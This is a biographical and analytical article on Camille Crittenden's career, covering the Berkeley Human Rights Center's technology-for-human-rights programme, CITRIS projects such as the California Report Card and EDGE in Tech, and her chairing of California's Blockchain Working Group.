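# Camille Crittenden: from the UC Berkeley Human Rights Center to the leadership of CITRIS

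## From musicology to the Human Rights Center at Berkeley

Camille Crittenden is the executive director of CITRIS and the Banatao Institute, a technology research institute of the University of California (UC). CITRIS, short for the Center for Information Technology Research in the Interest of Society, serves the Berkeley, Davis, Merced and Santa Cruz campuses. Crittenden trained as a musicologist, worked as a fundraiser, and then ran the Human Rights Center at UC Berkeley's law school, where she helped start a programme on technology in human rights work. She moved to CITRIS in 2012.

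Most of the dates below come from her official CITRIS biography, *Camille Crittenden*, and CDDRL's announcement of a 2014 talk at Stanford, *Technology for Social Benefit and Civic Engagement*.

| Dates | Post |
|---|---|
| Undated, before the Human Rights Center | Fundraising and public relations at San Francisco Opera and University of California Press; assistant dean for development, International and Area Studies, UC Berkeley |
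| Until 2012 | Executive director, Human Rights Center |
| From May 2012 | Head of the Data and Democracy Initiative, a CITRIS programme on digital tools for civic participation |
| From May 2013 | Deputy director of CITRIS, later executive director |
| 2019–20 | Chair of the California Blockchain Working Group, which advised the state legislature on a type of shared transaction record |
| 2020–21 | Co-chair of a subcommittee of the UC Presidential Working Group on AI, which drafted principles for the university's own use of AI; afterwards a member of the UC AI Council |

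### Operetta, then fundraising

Crittenden holds an M.A. and a Ph.D. in musicology from Duke University. *Johann Strauss and Vienna: Operetta and the Politics of Popular Culture* (Crittenden, 2000) is about operetta, a light form of opera with spoken dialogue, and especially the operettas of the younger Johann Strauss, who is best known for his waltzes. Viennese operetta developed in the last decades of the Habsburg Empire, and according to the publisher's summary, no composer was better suited than Strauss to express the city's pride and anxiety in those years. After an overview of the genre, Crittenden uses Strauss's stage works as case studies of how a piece and its audience influence each other, then traces the composer's standing as a national icon through the twentieth century.

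Crittenden has linked her later career to playing music more than to studying it. In UC Tech News' *Q&A with Camille Crittenden*, she said that her favourite roles were accompanist and chamber musician, which taught her to listen carefully, to agree with others on the result they wanted, and to hold herself and them to the work it needed. Performing also gave her practice in taking criticism well. She credited her doctorate with preparing her for academic leadership. She called her path "non-linear" and said that jobs in nonprofits, government and universities had helped her deal with many sorts of people, including students who doubt their direction.

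In *Camille Crittenden*, a profile published by TheBridge for people who work between technology and politics, Crittenden says her current role is nothing like what she imagined in graduate school. She says her skills in writing, public speaking, project management and fundraising carried over.

The jobs fit the drier version better. Crittenden worked in public relations and development (raising money from donors) at San Francisco Opera and at University of California Press. She also raised money for International and Area Studies, a division of UC Berkeley, as its assistant dean for development. Her biographies give no dates for these posts. But a musicologist with years of fundraising experience was a plausible person to run a research centre, because of how such centres are funded.

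### Two directors

A university research centre is separate from the departments that do most of the teaching. It brings together professors and students from several disciplines to work on one problem, and it usually has to keep raising grants and gifts to operate. Many centres split the leadership between a faculty director and an executive director. The faculty director is a professor who sets the direction of the research and often leads studies. The executive director is the senior administrator, in charge of staff, budget, donors and publicity.

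The Human Rights Center's faculty director was Eric Stover, an adjunct professor of law and public health. According to CITRIS's announcement of her move, Crittenden was responsible for overall administration, "including fundraising, communications, and outreach", and helped to develop the programme in human rights, technology and new media.

*Guantánamo and Its Aftermath* (Fletcher, Stover and colleagues, 2008), published in November 2008, studied what became of men released from US detention at Guantánamo Bay. Stover and Laurel Fletcher, who directed the law school's human rights clinic, were the principal investigators and lead authors. The acknowledgements thank Crittenden for "further editorial assistance" (she told TheBridge that copyediting is her guilty pleasure). They also thank a foundation and two couples for funding the research, and the Open Society Institute for funding translation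 and dissemination, the kind of support an executive director has to secure.

None of the published biographies gives the year Crittenden became executive director. The earliest dated evidence of her at the centre is the 2008 acknowledgement, which does not give her title, so it is unclear whether she already held the post.

### What the centre investigated

The Human Rights Center opened in 1994 with money from the Sandler Family Supporting Foundation. SourceWatch's *Human Rights Center of the University of California* quotes the centre as saying it has conducted major investigations in more than a dozen countries, including Iraq, Rwanda, Uganda, Burma and the United States. According to Idealist's directory entry, *Human Rights Center*, it researches "war crimes and other serious violations" of humanitarian and human rights law and trains students and advocates to do such research.

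Before Berkeley, Stover was executive director of Physicians for Human Rights and ran the science and human rights programme of the American Association for the Advancement of Science, The Daily Aztec reported. Dobbins adds in *Off the Cuff*, an interview for Oberlin College's student newspaper, that Stover used forensic anthropology, the study of human remains for legal purposes, and helped launch the International Campaign to Ban Landmines.

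For the Human Rights Center's Guantánamo report, researchers interviewed 112 people between July 2007 and July 2008. Sixty-two were former detainees, living in nine countries, whom the United States had held without trial for an average of just over three years. Only six of the 62 had regular jobs, and two-thirds reported lasting psychological and emotional trauma.

Other studies were population surveys. In *So We Will Never Forget*, Pham, Vinck and colleagues (2009) asked Cambodians about the court then preparing to try leaders of the Khmer Rouge, the regime that ruled the country in the 1970s. Transparency International Cambodia's summary of the study, also titled *So We Will Never Forget*, describes the sampling. The researchers drew 125 of the country's 1,621 communes, giving larger communes a proportionally larger chance, then picked two villages at random in each and interviewed 1,000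 adults across the 250 villages. This gives adults in large and small communes a roughly similar chance of selection, so the answers can represent the country. In the Democratic Republic of Congo, the centre and two partners surveyed 2,620 people in late 2007. According to Friends of the Congo's *Living With Fear*, 80 percent said they had fled their homes at least three times in fifteen years, and 66 percent had lost a house to destruction or confiscation.

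Research like this is credible but slow, because interviewers have to travel and they arrive after the event. By 2009 many people living near a massacre or a police beating had a mobile phone, and the technology programme grew out of that change.

### The Soul of the New Machine

Accounts differ on how much of the programme was Crittenden's doing. MediaShift's *Camille Crittenden* says she "developed" it, while CITRIS's biography says she "helped to develop" it. Crittenden told UC Tech News that she "helped launch" it, and her own, more modest wording seems the one to trust.

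The idea was to give human rights groups new tools for work they already did, both gathering and documenting evidence and advocacy, which means getting the public and governments to respond to that evidence. The centre held an international conference on these two uses, "The Soul of the New Machine: Human Rights, Technology, and New Media", in Berkeley in May 2009. The MacArthur Foundation's *International Conference on "The Soul of the New Machine"* dates it to 3–5 May, while Tor Project's *Andrew at Soul of a New Machine Conference*, a notice from the makers of anonymous-browsing software, lists only the 4th and 5th. The programme included speeches, panels, workshops and an exhibition hall where activists could try software with its developers present. More than 250 people came, according to Pop Culture Activist's *Advancing the New Machine* (2011), which reprints the announcement of the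 follow-up conference.

Others took part from a distance. Rising Voices' *A New Era of Human Rights Advocacy*, by one of the speakers, describes a parallel event in New York and viewing groups in Colombia and Egypt that joined by chat and Twitter. In New York, Lova Rakotomalala presented the work of bloggers in Madagascar who had started out documenting everyday life and later reported on a coup. The Colombian group met in the library of San Javier La Loma, a poor and recently violent district on the edge of Medellín. The stream was in English, local schoolchildren lost interest, and the librarian talked to them about human rights and the French Revolution until a teacher could interpret.

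The conference also had a competition, the Mobile Challenge, for uses of mobile phones in human rights investigation and advocacy. Steed (2009), in *Two Mobile Innovation Challenges currently open for submissions*, advertised prizes of $15,000, $10,000 and $5,000. The best account of how the competition ran is Knight Foundation's *Media, Information and Communication Contests* (2009), a study of 29 such contests. The Mobile Challenge received fifty entries from 23 countries. Applicants posted them on the site of NetSquared, the network that ran the contest with the centre, where anyone in its community could comment and the applicants could revise. During one week, registered users each voted for three to five projects. The centre removed projects that did not fit its aims, leaving ten finalists, and a panel of technologists and human rights specialists chose the winners.

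The judges cared more about a new use than a new device, so an old technology was acceptable if nobody had applied it to human rights in that way. The centre also wanted to introduce human rights organisations to phone developers, so that the organisations would consider phones and the developers would consider human rights.

The top prize went to Guardian, a plan for a phone on Google's open-source Android system that would hide its users and their data. Knight Foundation lists three more winners, one more than there were prizes:

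- Freedom Fone, from Zimbabwe, was free software for setting up dial-in information services in any language.
- Handheld Human Rights used text messages to link people reporting abuses to a central website.
- Bug4Good was a portable device meant to protect field workers and witnesses.

An Egyptian finalist had a simpler scheme. Anyone facing an abuse could record it and send it to a fixed number, which would immediately forward it to many people working in the field.

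The contest was small compared with the Knight Foundation's own, which drew some 2,300 entries in 2008–09 and gave away up to $5 million a year. The Berkeley centre offered its winners no further support, although NetSquared found them mentors. At least one prize was well spent. In *April 26*, a post on the Guardian Project's blog, n8fr8 (2011) recalled first pitching the idea at the 2009 conference and called the $15,000 the project's seed funding. By 2011 Guardian had a core development team and was building a secure phone camera with WITNESS, an organisation that trains people to film abuses.

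The team presented the camera at the centre's second conference, "Advancing the New Machine", in Berkeley on 26 and 27 April 2011. Phuong Pham, the centre's director of research and a co-organiser, wrote to panelists that the first conference had worked out who was doing what and where, and that the second was for lessons learned and the difficulties ahead. *Advancing the New Machine* (Senior, 2011), a reply on the Guardian developers' mailing list, reproduces the letter, which a member of the team had forwarded. The surviving notices do not name Crittenden as an organiser of either conference, so it is safer to credit her with helping to build the programme than with designing the events.

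### Shame, and the danger of recording

The scheme relied on an old assumption in human rights work, that when investigators expose an abuse, public outrage will shame the government responsible into changing course. Activists call this the mobilisation of shame. If the assumption is right, making abuses easier to expose should reduce their number.

Trevor Paglen, an artist and geographer known for tracking down secret government sites, opened the 2009 conference with doubts about its premise. Gina Klein Jorasch, who covered the event for the Stanford Social Innovation Review, reported two of his worries. The first was that people who already see so much trivia and so many embarrassing videos online may feel little horror at real atrocities. The second was that some perpetrators now smile and wave at the camera, which suggests that being seen does not shame them.

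The centre's own publications contained evidence for Paglen's view. Six months earlier, in the foreword to the Guantánamo report, the former war crimes judge Patricia Wald noted a "plethora of published stories, documentaries, and exposés" about the treatment of detainees. No impartial and thorough investigation of those responsible had followed. Fletcher and colleagues therefore called for an independent commission with the power to compel testimony, in effect conceding that publicity had not been enough.

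Other speakers answered Paglen with examples. In the strongest, Yvette Alberdingk Thijm of WITNESS said that films made by local people in eastern Congo had reduced voluntary recruitment of child soldiers and pushed the issue up the international agenda. This is a claim about results, but it came from the organisation that ran the project, and Jorasch's report gives no figures. It also fits poorly with the theory of shame, because if fewer children volunteered, the films presumably worked by persuading families and would-be recruits, not by embarrassing commanders. Most of the remaining examples concerned reach or evidence: a blogging network with more than 150 contributors, a simulation of Guantánamo in the virtual world Second Life, and Paglen's own photograph of a secret CIA prison. They show that technology could make abuses visible, which Paglen had not disputed.

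Judith Dueck of HURIDOCS suggested a more promising approach. Her organisation supplied databases and a standard vocabulary for recording victims, perpetrators and events, so that investigators could search large amounts of testimony. Courts can use evidence in that form even if the accused feels no shame.

The organisers cautioned that "information technologies alone will not make the difference", according to the 2011 announcement that Pop Culture Activist reprinted. They expected the difference to come from human rights workers using tools designed for them. That is sensible, but it does not answer Paglen's point, because the human rights workers were also relying on shame.

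The other, more practical objection was that a phone used to record a crime also holds the name, number and location of the person who recorded it. The danger was plain in San Javier La Loma, where a member of the local media project wrote after the broadcast that some of the perpetrators still walked through the neighbourhood as if nothing had happened. The students there had just heard experts in Berkeley discuss how to encrypt testimony in case somebody stole the hard drives.

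The speakers and contestants had better answers on this. The judges rewarded Guardian and Bug4Good, which both aimed to protect the person holding the device. In 2011 the conference had a separate panel on security, and Katrin Verclas of MobileActive.org offered a checklist for anyone collecting data by phone. It covered whether the data on the handset was encrypted, whether others could read the text messages in transit, and what the collector would do when the police asked for the records. Perhaps her best question was whether identifying details needed to be kept at all, since they can't be stolen if they are never stored.

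Protection also makes a recording harder for a court or a newspaper to check, however, because it reveals less about who made it, where and when. Reports sent in by phone do not replace surveys like the one in Cambodia. They come from people who own a phone, have a signal and are brave enough to send something, so nobody can tell from them how common an abuse is. In 2011, Megan Price of Benetech, a nonprofit that builds software for human rights groups, warned that bad data can be worse than none and urged investigators to compare several sources.

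### After 2012

Crittenden left for CITRIS in May 2012, and the programme's best-known achievements came later, under other people. Alexa Koenig, who had worked on the Guantánamo report as a doctoral student, took over as executive director. Keith Hiatt, a lawyer, directed the technology programme before moving to Benetech, according to Data & Society's *Keith Hiatt*, which gives no dates for his time there. In 2015 the MacArthur Foundation gave the centre its award for creative and effective institutions. The Investigations Lab followed. Its students find and verify social media videos and posts for human rights groups and lawyers.

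In 2020 the centre and the United Nations human rights office released the Berkeley Protocol, international standards for investigations that use publicly available digital material. The protocol covers how to collect, verify and preserve the material so that it can hold up in court, and how to protect people whom an investigation might expose. Crittenden told UC Tech News only that she had helped launch a programme which "has since flourished", and she has claimed no part in the protocol.

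## Rise at CITRIS and the programmes Crittenden co-founded

Crittenden joined CITRIS, an engineering institute, in May 2012. Gray Davis, then governor of California, had created it in 2001 as one of four institutes for science and innovation at the University of California. According to UC Merced (2026), the aim was to turn university research into working applications, companies and new industries more quickly. CITRIS works on information technology and the public problems it might help with, while the other three institutes work on biosciences, telecommunications and nanotechnology. CITRIS researchers have built farm robots, studied solar panels over canals and monitored flood barriers in Yuba County. In 2016 the institute added "and the Banatao Institute" to its name, after its early supporters Dado and Maria Banatao.

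The founding law did not mention artificial intelligence. In 2026, a state senator proposed letting one of the four institutes add it as a research field. Crittenden welcomed the bill mainly as publicity, according to CITRIS's *Crittenden comments on state AI research bill*. She said all four institutes already used AI and the amendment would "highlight the work that we are already doing".

Like the Human Rights Center, CITRIS has both a faculty director and an executive director. Crittenden told UC Tech News that she and the faculty director together oversee the institute's research and operations. CITRIS's *Meet Our Team* lists campus directors for Davis, Merced and Santa Cruz. Other directors run programmes in aviation, climate, health and technology policy, as well as a nanofabrication laboratory and an accelerator for start-up companies. CITRIS also has departments for fundraising, corporate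 relations, buildings, events, communications and finance. Crittenden has worked with at least three faculty directors: Paul Wright, Costas Spanos and Alexandre Bayen.

### Executive director twice

Crittenden's titles are easy to confuse because she has held two different executive director posts at CITRIS. In 2012 she became executive director of the Data and Democracy Initiative, a programme inside the institute. According to CITRIS's announcement, she later became deputy director of the institute and kept her first job. Wright, then the director, praised her "strong knowledge of fundraising".

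Crittenden probably became executive director of CITRIS between January and August 2019. She was deputy director when she gave the keynote at a UC cybersecurity conference on 24 October 2018, and UC Tech News' *Camille Crittenden Talks Diversity (video)* (2019) still used that title on 9 January 2019. By 6 August 2019, a CITRIS Policy Lab headline used "E.D." instead. She still held the post on 15 September 2026, when CITRIS's *In the News* noted her interview with CBS News about AI safeguards. She was also one of two CITRIS investigators awarded research money in a $3.4 million round of UC Noyce Initiative grants, announced in April 2026.

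### Data and dialogue

The Data and Democracy Initiative started from the political philosopher Hannah Arendt's remark that "to be free and to act are the same". CITRIS therefore set out to determine what data people need to take informed political action locally, nationally or online. It also wanted to give them somewhere to talk, because the internet and cable television supplied plenty of information but few chances for dialogue.

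Ken Goldberg, a Berkeley engineering professor known for robotics, was the initiative's faculty director. Its best-documented project is the California Report Card, a website for phones and computers that Goldberg's team developed with Gavin Newsom, then the state's lieutenant governor. The site opened on 28 January 2014.

Nelimarkka, Nonnecke and colleagues (2014), in *Comparing Three Online Civic Engagement Platforms using the Spectrum of Public Participation*, describe how it worked. A visitor first graded California from A+ to F on six matters:

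- the rollout of the Affordable Care Act, the federal health insurance law
- the quality of public schools
- the cost of state colleges and universities
- undocumented immigrants' access to state services
- marijuana law
- marriage rights for same-sex couples

After visitors entered each grade, the site showed them the median and let them change their own. The software stored both grades so that the researchers could measure how far people moved towards the median.

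Visitors could then propose an issue for a future report card and grade other people's proposals on importance and on how well the state was handling the issue. Each proposal appeared as a coffee mug on a café table, positioned using principal component analysis, a standard way of compressing data. A visitor's grades on the six issues can be treated as a point in six-dimensional space. The method finds the direction in which people differ most, then the direction at right angles to it that accounts for most of the remaining difference. These two directions became the length and width of the table, so mugs close together belonged to people who had graded the state similarly.

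The software also selected which mugs a visitor saw. It weighted each proposal by the standard error of its average grade, a measure of how uncertain that average still was. For *n* grades with standard deviation *s*, the standard error is *s*/√*n*, so a proposal with four grades had twice the weight of an equally divisive one with sixteen and was more likely to appear. The Report Card thus directed visitors to proposals that few people had graded, or that people had graded very differently, whereas in an ordinary list the top entries get most of the attention and stay at the top.

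### Who took part, and what came of it

By July 2014 the site had drawn 9,124 visitors, who had given more than 30,000 grades and suggested over 500 issues. Almost half of the participants did not grade anyone else's proposal, while a quarter graded more than six.

Nelimarkka and colleagues tested whether people preferred proposals from people who had graded the six issues similarly. They found a correlation of 0.04, close to zero, and concluded that participants could value ideas from people with different views. That may be right, but six grades for government performance are a crude measure of politics, and a third of the proposals concerned education and the environment, where a sensible idea doesn't necessarily show which side its author is on. The researchers themselves suggested that later work sort participants more clearly, for instance into Democrats and Republicans.

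In their paper, Crittenden, Goldberg, Newsom and ten co-authors were more critical of the design. They scored the Report Card against three rival systems on a scale adapted from the International Association of Public Participation, with up to nine points for each of five levels.

| Level | What earned points | Consider.it | Reflect | Open Town Hall | Report Card |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inform | A description of the problem, with factual material | 9 | 9 | 9 | 4 |
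| Consult | A way to submit a contribution | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Involve | Replies from officials; a way to show which contributions matter | 0 | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| Collaborate | Reading and commenting on others' contributions, and help in making sense of them | 2 | 9 | 9 | 2 |
| Empower | A formal way of making decisions | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | Out of 45 | 20 | 30 | 33 | 18 |

The designers' own system, the Report Card, came last. The scale counts features without measuring how well they work, so the careful choice of which proposals to display earned no points. Even so, the Report Card's two weakest results against the other systems were in data and dialogue, both of which CITRIS had set out to offer. It collected opinions well but supplied little factual material, and users could not comment on proposals, a restriction the designers attributed mainly to privacy.

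The project's claim to political influence rests on one episode. On 20 March 2014 Newsom announced that disaster preparedness, which participants had pushed up the list, was now his top priority. "Frankly, I didn't see that coming at all," he said in Government Technology's *California Report Card Already Leads to Action*. Yet CITRIS's *Lt. Gov. Newsom Makes Disaster Preparedness Top Priority* describes him as a long-standing supporter of the cause who had helped launch a website about it as mayor of San Francisco. The Report Card probably did move the subject up his agenda, which is a real result, but he was easy to persuade because he already cared about it. Officials had no obligation to act on what participants wanted, as the zeros in the table's "Empower" row indicate.

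CITRIS had promised a second version of the California Report Card, focused on disasters, for July 2014. The version released in September instead emphasized a Spanish translation for the 30 percent of Californians who speak Spanish at home. By then more than 10,000 people from all 58 counties had taken part, according to CITRIS's *Bilingual California Report Card launches National Voter Registration Day* (2014).

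The Report Card's ten thousand participants were volunteers, and they may have been a poor guide to the views of a state of nearly forty million. The site took grades from anyone who found it, including people outside California, and its designers knew little about the participants. The Human Rights Center's survey in Cambodia reached a tenth as many people, but the researchers chose them at random. Newsom could fairly treat the Report Card's proposals as a source of ideas he had missed, but an ordinary poll would have been a better measure of what Californians wanted.

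The Civic Tech Field Guide's *California Report Card* (2021) lists the project as "stagnant or on pause", but its software continued in other projects. *Assessing Family Planning Training in Uganda using CAFE Platform* (Nonnecke, 2015), by Brandie Nonnecke, then research and development manager on the project, describes how the software was used to collect trainees' views of family planning courses. Crittenden co-authored papers on two later versions. *DevCAFE 1.0* (Nonnecke, Krishnan and colleagues, 2015) covers one for assessing development projects, and *Malasakit 2.0* (Nonnecke, Mohanty and colleagues, 2018) covers one that gathered ideas for reducing disaster risk in the Philippines. The Philippine version also recognised speech and worked with basic mobile phones, so people without a smartphone could use it.

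Goldberg was the public face of the Report Card, and its method grew out of Opinion Space, one of his earlier Berkeley projects. Crittenden ran the initiative that housed the Report Card and co-wrote the papers, but that is not enough to credit her with the design.

### The Policy Lab

Nonnecke was also Crittenden's partner in the CITRIS Policy Lab, which opened in autumn 2018. CITRIS's *Announcing new directors for expanded programs* describes a strategic planning process that produced both the lab and a research programme on the future of work. The lab brought together researchers from several disciplines to study technology policy, and it advised public officials and companies on AI, privacy, social media and disinformation. Its faculty advisers included Jennifer Granholm, a former governor of Michigan, and Hany Farid, a Berkeley computer scientist.

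CITRIS Policy Lab's *People* lists Crittenden and Nonnecke as co-founders and Nonnecke as director, while a biography of Nonnecke published by NISO, an information standards body, describes her as its founder. Crittenden said the two led it together. Nonnecke seems to have done more of the lab's public writing, with more than twice as many articles on its blog as Crittenden. She has since become senior director of policy at Americans for Responsible Innovation. The lab is now called CITRIS Tech Policy, and in July 2026 it was recruiting students for a graduate course on responsible engineering and technology policy.

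Crittenden often writes about who gets to take part in public life, the question behind the Data and Democracy Initiative. In July 2021 she wrote about California's 1967 open meetings law, which let members of state boards join a meeting remotely only if each place they joined from, even a private home, was open to the public. Much government business had moved online during the pandemic, and Crittenden argued for using technology to keep meetings open.

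That argument depends on the public having a decent internet connection. On 8 June 2022, Crittenden and Nonnecke published an article on the digital divide, the gap between people with and without good internet access. They wrote that one in four Americans had no high-speed internet at home. In the University of California's latest undergraduate survey, 40 percent of low-income students were concerned or very concerned about reliable access, compared with 28 percent of students without significant financial constraints. Some students had sat in car parks outside coffee shops and campus buildings to pick up a signal. Crittenden and Nonnecke argued that the university could help close the gap.

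The twelve-point difference supports their case that money matters. But 28 percent of comfortably-off students also worried about their connection, which suggests that helping poorer students with the bill would leave part of the problem unsolved, and that some of the trouble may lie in the networks themselves. The survey measured worry, though, which is less precise than measuring whether students can get online.

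The lab's most direct line to the legislature was the state's blockchain inquiry, which Crittenden chaired from within it.

### Women in technology

EDGE in Tech (Expanding Diversity and Gender Equity in Tech) began as the Women in Technology Initiative, a joint programme of CITRIS and Berkeley's College of Engineering. Crittenden founded it with Tsu-Jae King Liu, a former dean of the college who is now president of the National Academy of Engineering. CITRIS has given both 2016 and 2017 as the starting date. The most likely explanation is that the founders set it up in 2016 and held the first annual symposium in 2017, since *2024 EDGE in Tech Athena Award recipients embody diverse perspectives in tech*, a CITRIS notice, calls that year's symposium the eighth. The present name dates from 2021.

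The programme aimed for women to hold a proportionate share of technical jobs at every level in companies, universities and government, and to be paid fairly for them. It pursued this through an annual symposium, workshops, student research, and the Athena Awards for people and organisations that help women into technology. It also used money from Google to support ¡Valle!, a training programme for students in California's Central Valley.

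In the UC Tech News interview, Crittenden described the problem as one of hostile workplaces, stereotypes, a shortage of role models and the small number of women who hold patents, and said all of this was worse for women of colour. In cybersecurity, the subject of that year's symposium, women made up less than a fifth of the workforce.

She wanted changes in both culture and policy. She thought company leaders should set the tone, train new managers to draw out different views, measure whether employees feel they belong, and reward progress in annual reviews, and that men had to take part as well as women. In law, she favoured ending non-disclosure agreements in sexual harassment cases, strengthening protection against discrimination (she mentioned investors who harass the founders of start-ups), and extending rules like California's 2018 law on women in the boardroom.

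Non-disclosure agreements are the best example of why she wanted both. A company can hardly fix a culture of harassment if its settlements keep the harassment secret, and its leaders may not much want to lift that secrecy. Crittenden acknowledged that women's rights advocates disagreed about banning them, presumably because some victims want privacy too, but she argued that the agreements protect the perpetrator more often than the victim.

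Crittenden cited research on the harm that stereotypes do, but none showing that the remedies she proposed, such as leadership training and new measures in annual reviews, lead to more women being hired or staying. She firmly believed that handing hiring and promotion decisions to algorithms trained on biased data would fail.

EDGE in Tech is open to the same criticism. Its awards reached their tenth year in 2026, and some winners have impressive records. According to CITRIS, Ada Developers Academy, a free programming school, has enrolled more than 1,300 students, and its graduates start on average salaries above $120,000. But the academy achieved those results before it won the award. An award brings publicity and perhaps encouragement, but neither is much evidence that EDGE in Tech has raised women's share of technical jobs. CITRIS now classes EDGE in Tech as a "legacy initiative", and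 its Innovation Hub continues the mission and presents the awards.

### Advice to humanities students

Crittenden has also argued that the word "tech" should cover more than programming. She told UC Tech News that many employers need managers who understand technical ideas, even if they are not fluent in a particular programming language, and that technical work includes design, communications and governance.

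She developed this point in a podcast for TechGuide, telling students they did not need a science or engineering degree to work in the industry. Humanities students can offer clear communication, critical thinking and adaptability, and the suggestions that accompany the episode include marketing, technology policy and writing the text that guides people through software. She urged students to use internships to try out different kinds of work. She said they could draft a cover letter with AI but should add their own experience and personality, because hiring managers can spot generated text.

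Her own career is an encouraging but unusual example. She moved into technology in mid-career, after years of fundraising and management. A new musicology graduate would find it harder to persuade a software company to hire them, which may be why she emphasised internships so strongly.

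## Chairing California's Blockchain Working Group

Assembly Bill 2658, by Assemblymember Ian Calderon, became law in California in September 2018. It required the state's Government Operations Agency to appoint a working group on blockchain, a kind of shared record best known as the technology behind Bitcoin. The group had to evaluate blockchain's uses, risks, benefits and legal implications for state government and California businesses, and report by 1 July 2020. The bill also included a rough definition of blockchain for the group to improve.

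In August 2019, Kang reported in *CITRIS E.D. Camille Crittenden named Chair of California Blockchain Working Group* that Marybel Batjer, the agency's secretary, had chosen Crittenden as chair. Crittenden, a co-founder of the CITRIS Policy Lab, said then that blockchain held "promising opportunities" in land records, legal evidence, supply chains and health data.

The group delivered its report, *Blockchain in California: A Roadmap*, in July 2020. In her opening letter, Crittenden gives the number of members as 21, but Kang gives it as 20, as does Crittenden in a later essay. The report's member list (California Blockchain Working Group, 2020) has 20 names, including hers. It omits Kai Stinchcombe, a consumer representative who withdrew before the group finished its work.

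The members included state technology chiefs, lawyers, a Berkeley city councilmember, Calderon and Senator Robert Hertzberg, who had his own blockchain bills. Several had a professional interest in the technology. One worked for Ripple, a blockchain payments company that also supported the report's design. The only remaining consumer representative had co-written the book *Enterprise Blockchain Has Arrived*, and the report's chapters on health records and food draw on it.

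The full group met seven times and received more than 150 public comments. Benedetto Neitz (2020) reports in *Blockchain in California* that each member wrote or co-wrote different sections and reviewed the rest. That probably explains why some parts of the report are much more enthusiastic than others.

### What makes something a blockchain

The group defined blockchain as technology for building decentralised systems in which people can verify shared data even if they have no prior reason to trust each other. Every such system needs at least one distributed ledger, a list of transactions with matching copies on several computers. Each new batch of entries usually contains a hash, a short code that software calculates from the previous batch, which lets participants check the order of transactions mathematically. If someone alters an old entry, its batch's hash changes and no longer matches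 the one stored in the next batch, so anyone with a copy can detect the change.

A blockchain may also include smart contracts, programs stored in the ledger that carry out an agreed step automatically. For example, when a dealer records a car sale, a smart contract could assign the number plate and create the registration.

Recording data on a blockchain doesn't make it true. If someone records that Sacramento reached 102 degrees on 14 March, the ledger can show who wrote the entry, when, and whether they retracted it, but not whether the temperature is correct.

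The group acknowledged that a central database can do nearly everything a blockchain can, and is generally faster, cheaper and easier to update. In its view, the only reason to choose blockchain is to avoid depending on one person or organisation to keep an honest record. Some of the group's own recommendations do poorly by that standard.

### Seven questions

For officials deciding whether a problem needs blockchain, the group adapted a framework that the World Economic Forum published in 2018. Sheila Warren, one of the framework's authors, was a member of the group. It has seven questions:

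1. **Can software represent the item digitally?** If not, blockchain won't work.
2. **Is a permanent record possible and desirable?** Everyone responsible for the item must agree on how to manage the record, and there must be no competing source of truth. Blockchain is also a poor choice for anything people may need to delete.
3. **Does the record contain private information?** That information should stay off the blockchain.
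4. **Does state regulation play a large part?** Regulators may need to join the project and have a way to check that it complies with the law.
5. **Would it help to remove a middleman?** Dealing directly might be much cheaper than using a broker, for instance.
6. **Do several participants need to write to the record as well as read it?**
7. **Are the participants trying to build trust in each other or in the system?**

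The last three questions are closest to the group's own reason for using blockchain. But none of the seven is directly about whether the participants could trust a public agency to run an ordinary database, so an official could answer yes to most of them and still be better off with the database.

### Things before people

Crittenden offered a simpler rule in CITRIS's *Blockchain for the public good*, an essay she wrote soon after the group delivered its report. She said the state should refine blockchain "first on things, not people". The things she meant were food on its way from farm to shop, vehicles and their parts, and documents in the State Archives. She wanted more caution over services for people in precarious circumstances, such as the homeless or unemployed. Sensitive records also raised problems of digital identification and cybersecurity that still needed work. A failed trial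 of unemployment benefits can leave someone unable to pay the rent, which is worse than the money wasted when a trial of food tracing fails.

Crittenden thought the state could use blockchain for birth, death and marriage certificates without risk to private information, but the working group was more careful. A county would normally store only a hash of each certificate. If the hash covers very little information, such as a name, an attacker can hash a list of likely names and look for a match. Adding random data before hashing guards against this, but nobody can remove an entry from the ledger if it turns out to be wrong or illegal.

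The State Archives are an easy case for her rule. They hold historic government records that are open to the public, so privacy is hardly a concern and a failure would directly affect few people. The working group called the project "relatively low-risk".

But the archives do badly on the sixth question, because they would be the only body adding records. Michele Neitz, the law professor who wrote that section, conceded that the archives might not need blockchain. Staff could instead sign each document digitally and distribute many copies. In her opening letter, Crittenden promised better access and more storage, but the archives could get both by putting their documents online in the ordinary way. Blockchain would make more sense if local governments or other states shared the same ledger, as the group suggested. Crittenden's rule is useful for finding projects where failure would do little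 harm, but it doesn't show how much those projects would benefit from blockchain.

Welfare payments are a harder case. Blockchain might speed up applications and reduce fraud, but a mistake could hurt people who depend on the money. State experts advised against any pilot, and the group recommended keeping any future trial small. This is consistent with Crittenden's rule. But the same chapter includes an argument for "CalCoin", a digital currency for paying benefits to people without bank accounts. The two passages give conflicting accounts of a British trial of welfare payments. In one, the trial was not viable because of its cost and limited use, while in the other it "demonstrated promise". The group made no formal recommendation on CalCoin.

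Refugee aid is some evidence against the rule. According to the report, the World Food Programme used blockchain to send food vouchers to 10,000 refugees in Pakistan, and the trial went so well that the United Nations planned to extend it to 500,000 Syrians in Jordan. Unlike California, though, a refugee camp may have no existing payment system to disrupt.

The group ruled out blockchain for internet voting for the time being. Crittenden's rule also suggests waiting, but for a different reason. The group objected that the worst problems lie outside the ledger. Malicious software on a voter's phone could display a vote for one candidate and send a vote for another, and the ledger would preserve the wrong vote. One thief could steal thousands of voters' digital keys, whereas anyone trying to vote in person a thousand times would probably get caught. The times recorded on the ledger might also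 help identify voters in a small electorate.

Practicing on food and car parts wouldn't solve any of these problems. Asking the seven questions wouldn't reveal them either, since an election involves many parties who distrust each other, and that is where blockchain is supposed to be most useful.

### Pilots and legal changes

The group recommended three pilots:

- **Motor vehicles.** The Department of Motor Vehicles had suggested a digital wallet for identification, a shared record of each vehicle's life, and a more secure way to exchange driver records with other states. It had put the work on hold because of the pandemic.
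- **Food tracing.** The Department of Food and Agriculture could combine data from growers, transporters, wholesalers and retailers to find contaminated products faster.
- **State Archives.** The Secretary of State could use blockchain to move the archives online.

Food tracing is the best of these. It tracks goods, and the data come from many separate businesses that may not trust each other. According to the report, members of IBM's Food Trust network, including Walmart, could trace food to its origin in seconds, compared with six or seven days by standard methods. Some of that gain presumably comes from recording everyone's data in one digital system, which a central database could also do.

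The digital wallet is harder to reconcile with "things, not people". At a meeting covered by Government Technology, one member, Arshad Noor, suggested that an independent agency might be a better choice to issue digital identification, leaving the department to register vehicles and license drivers.

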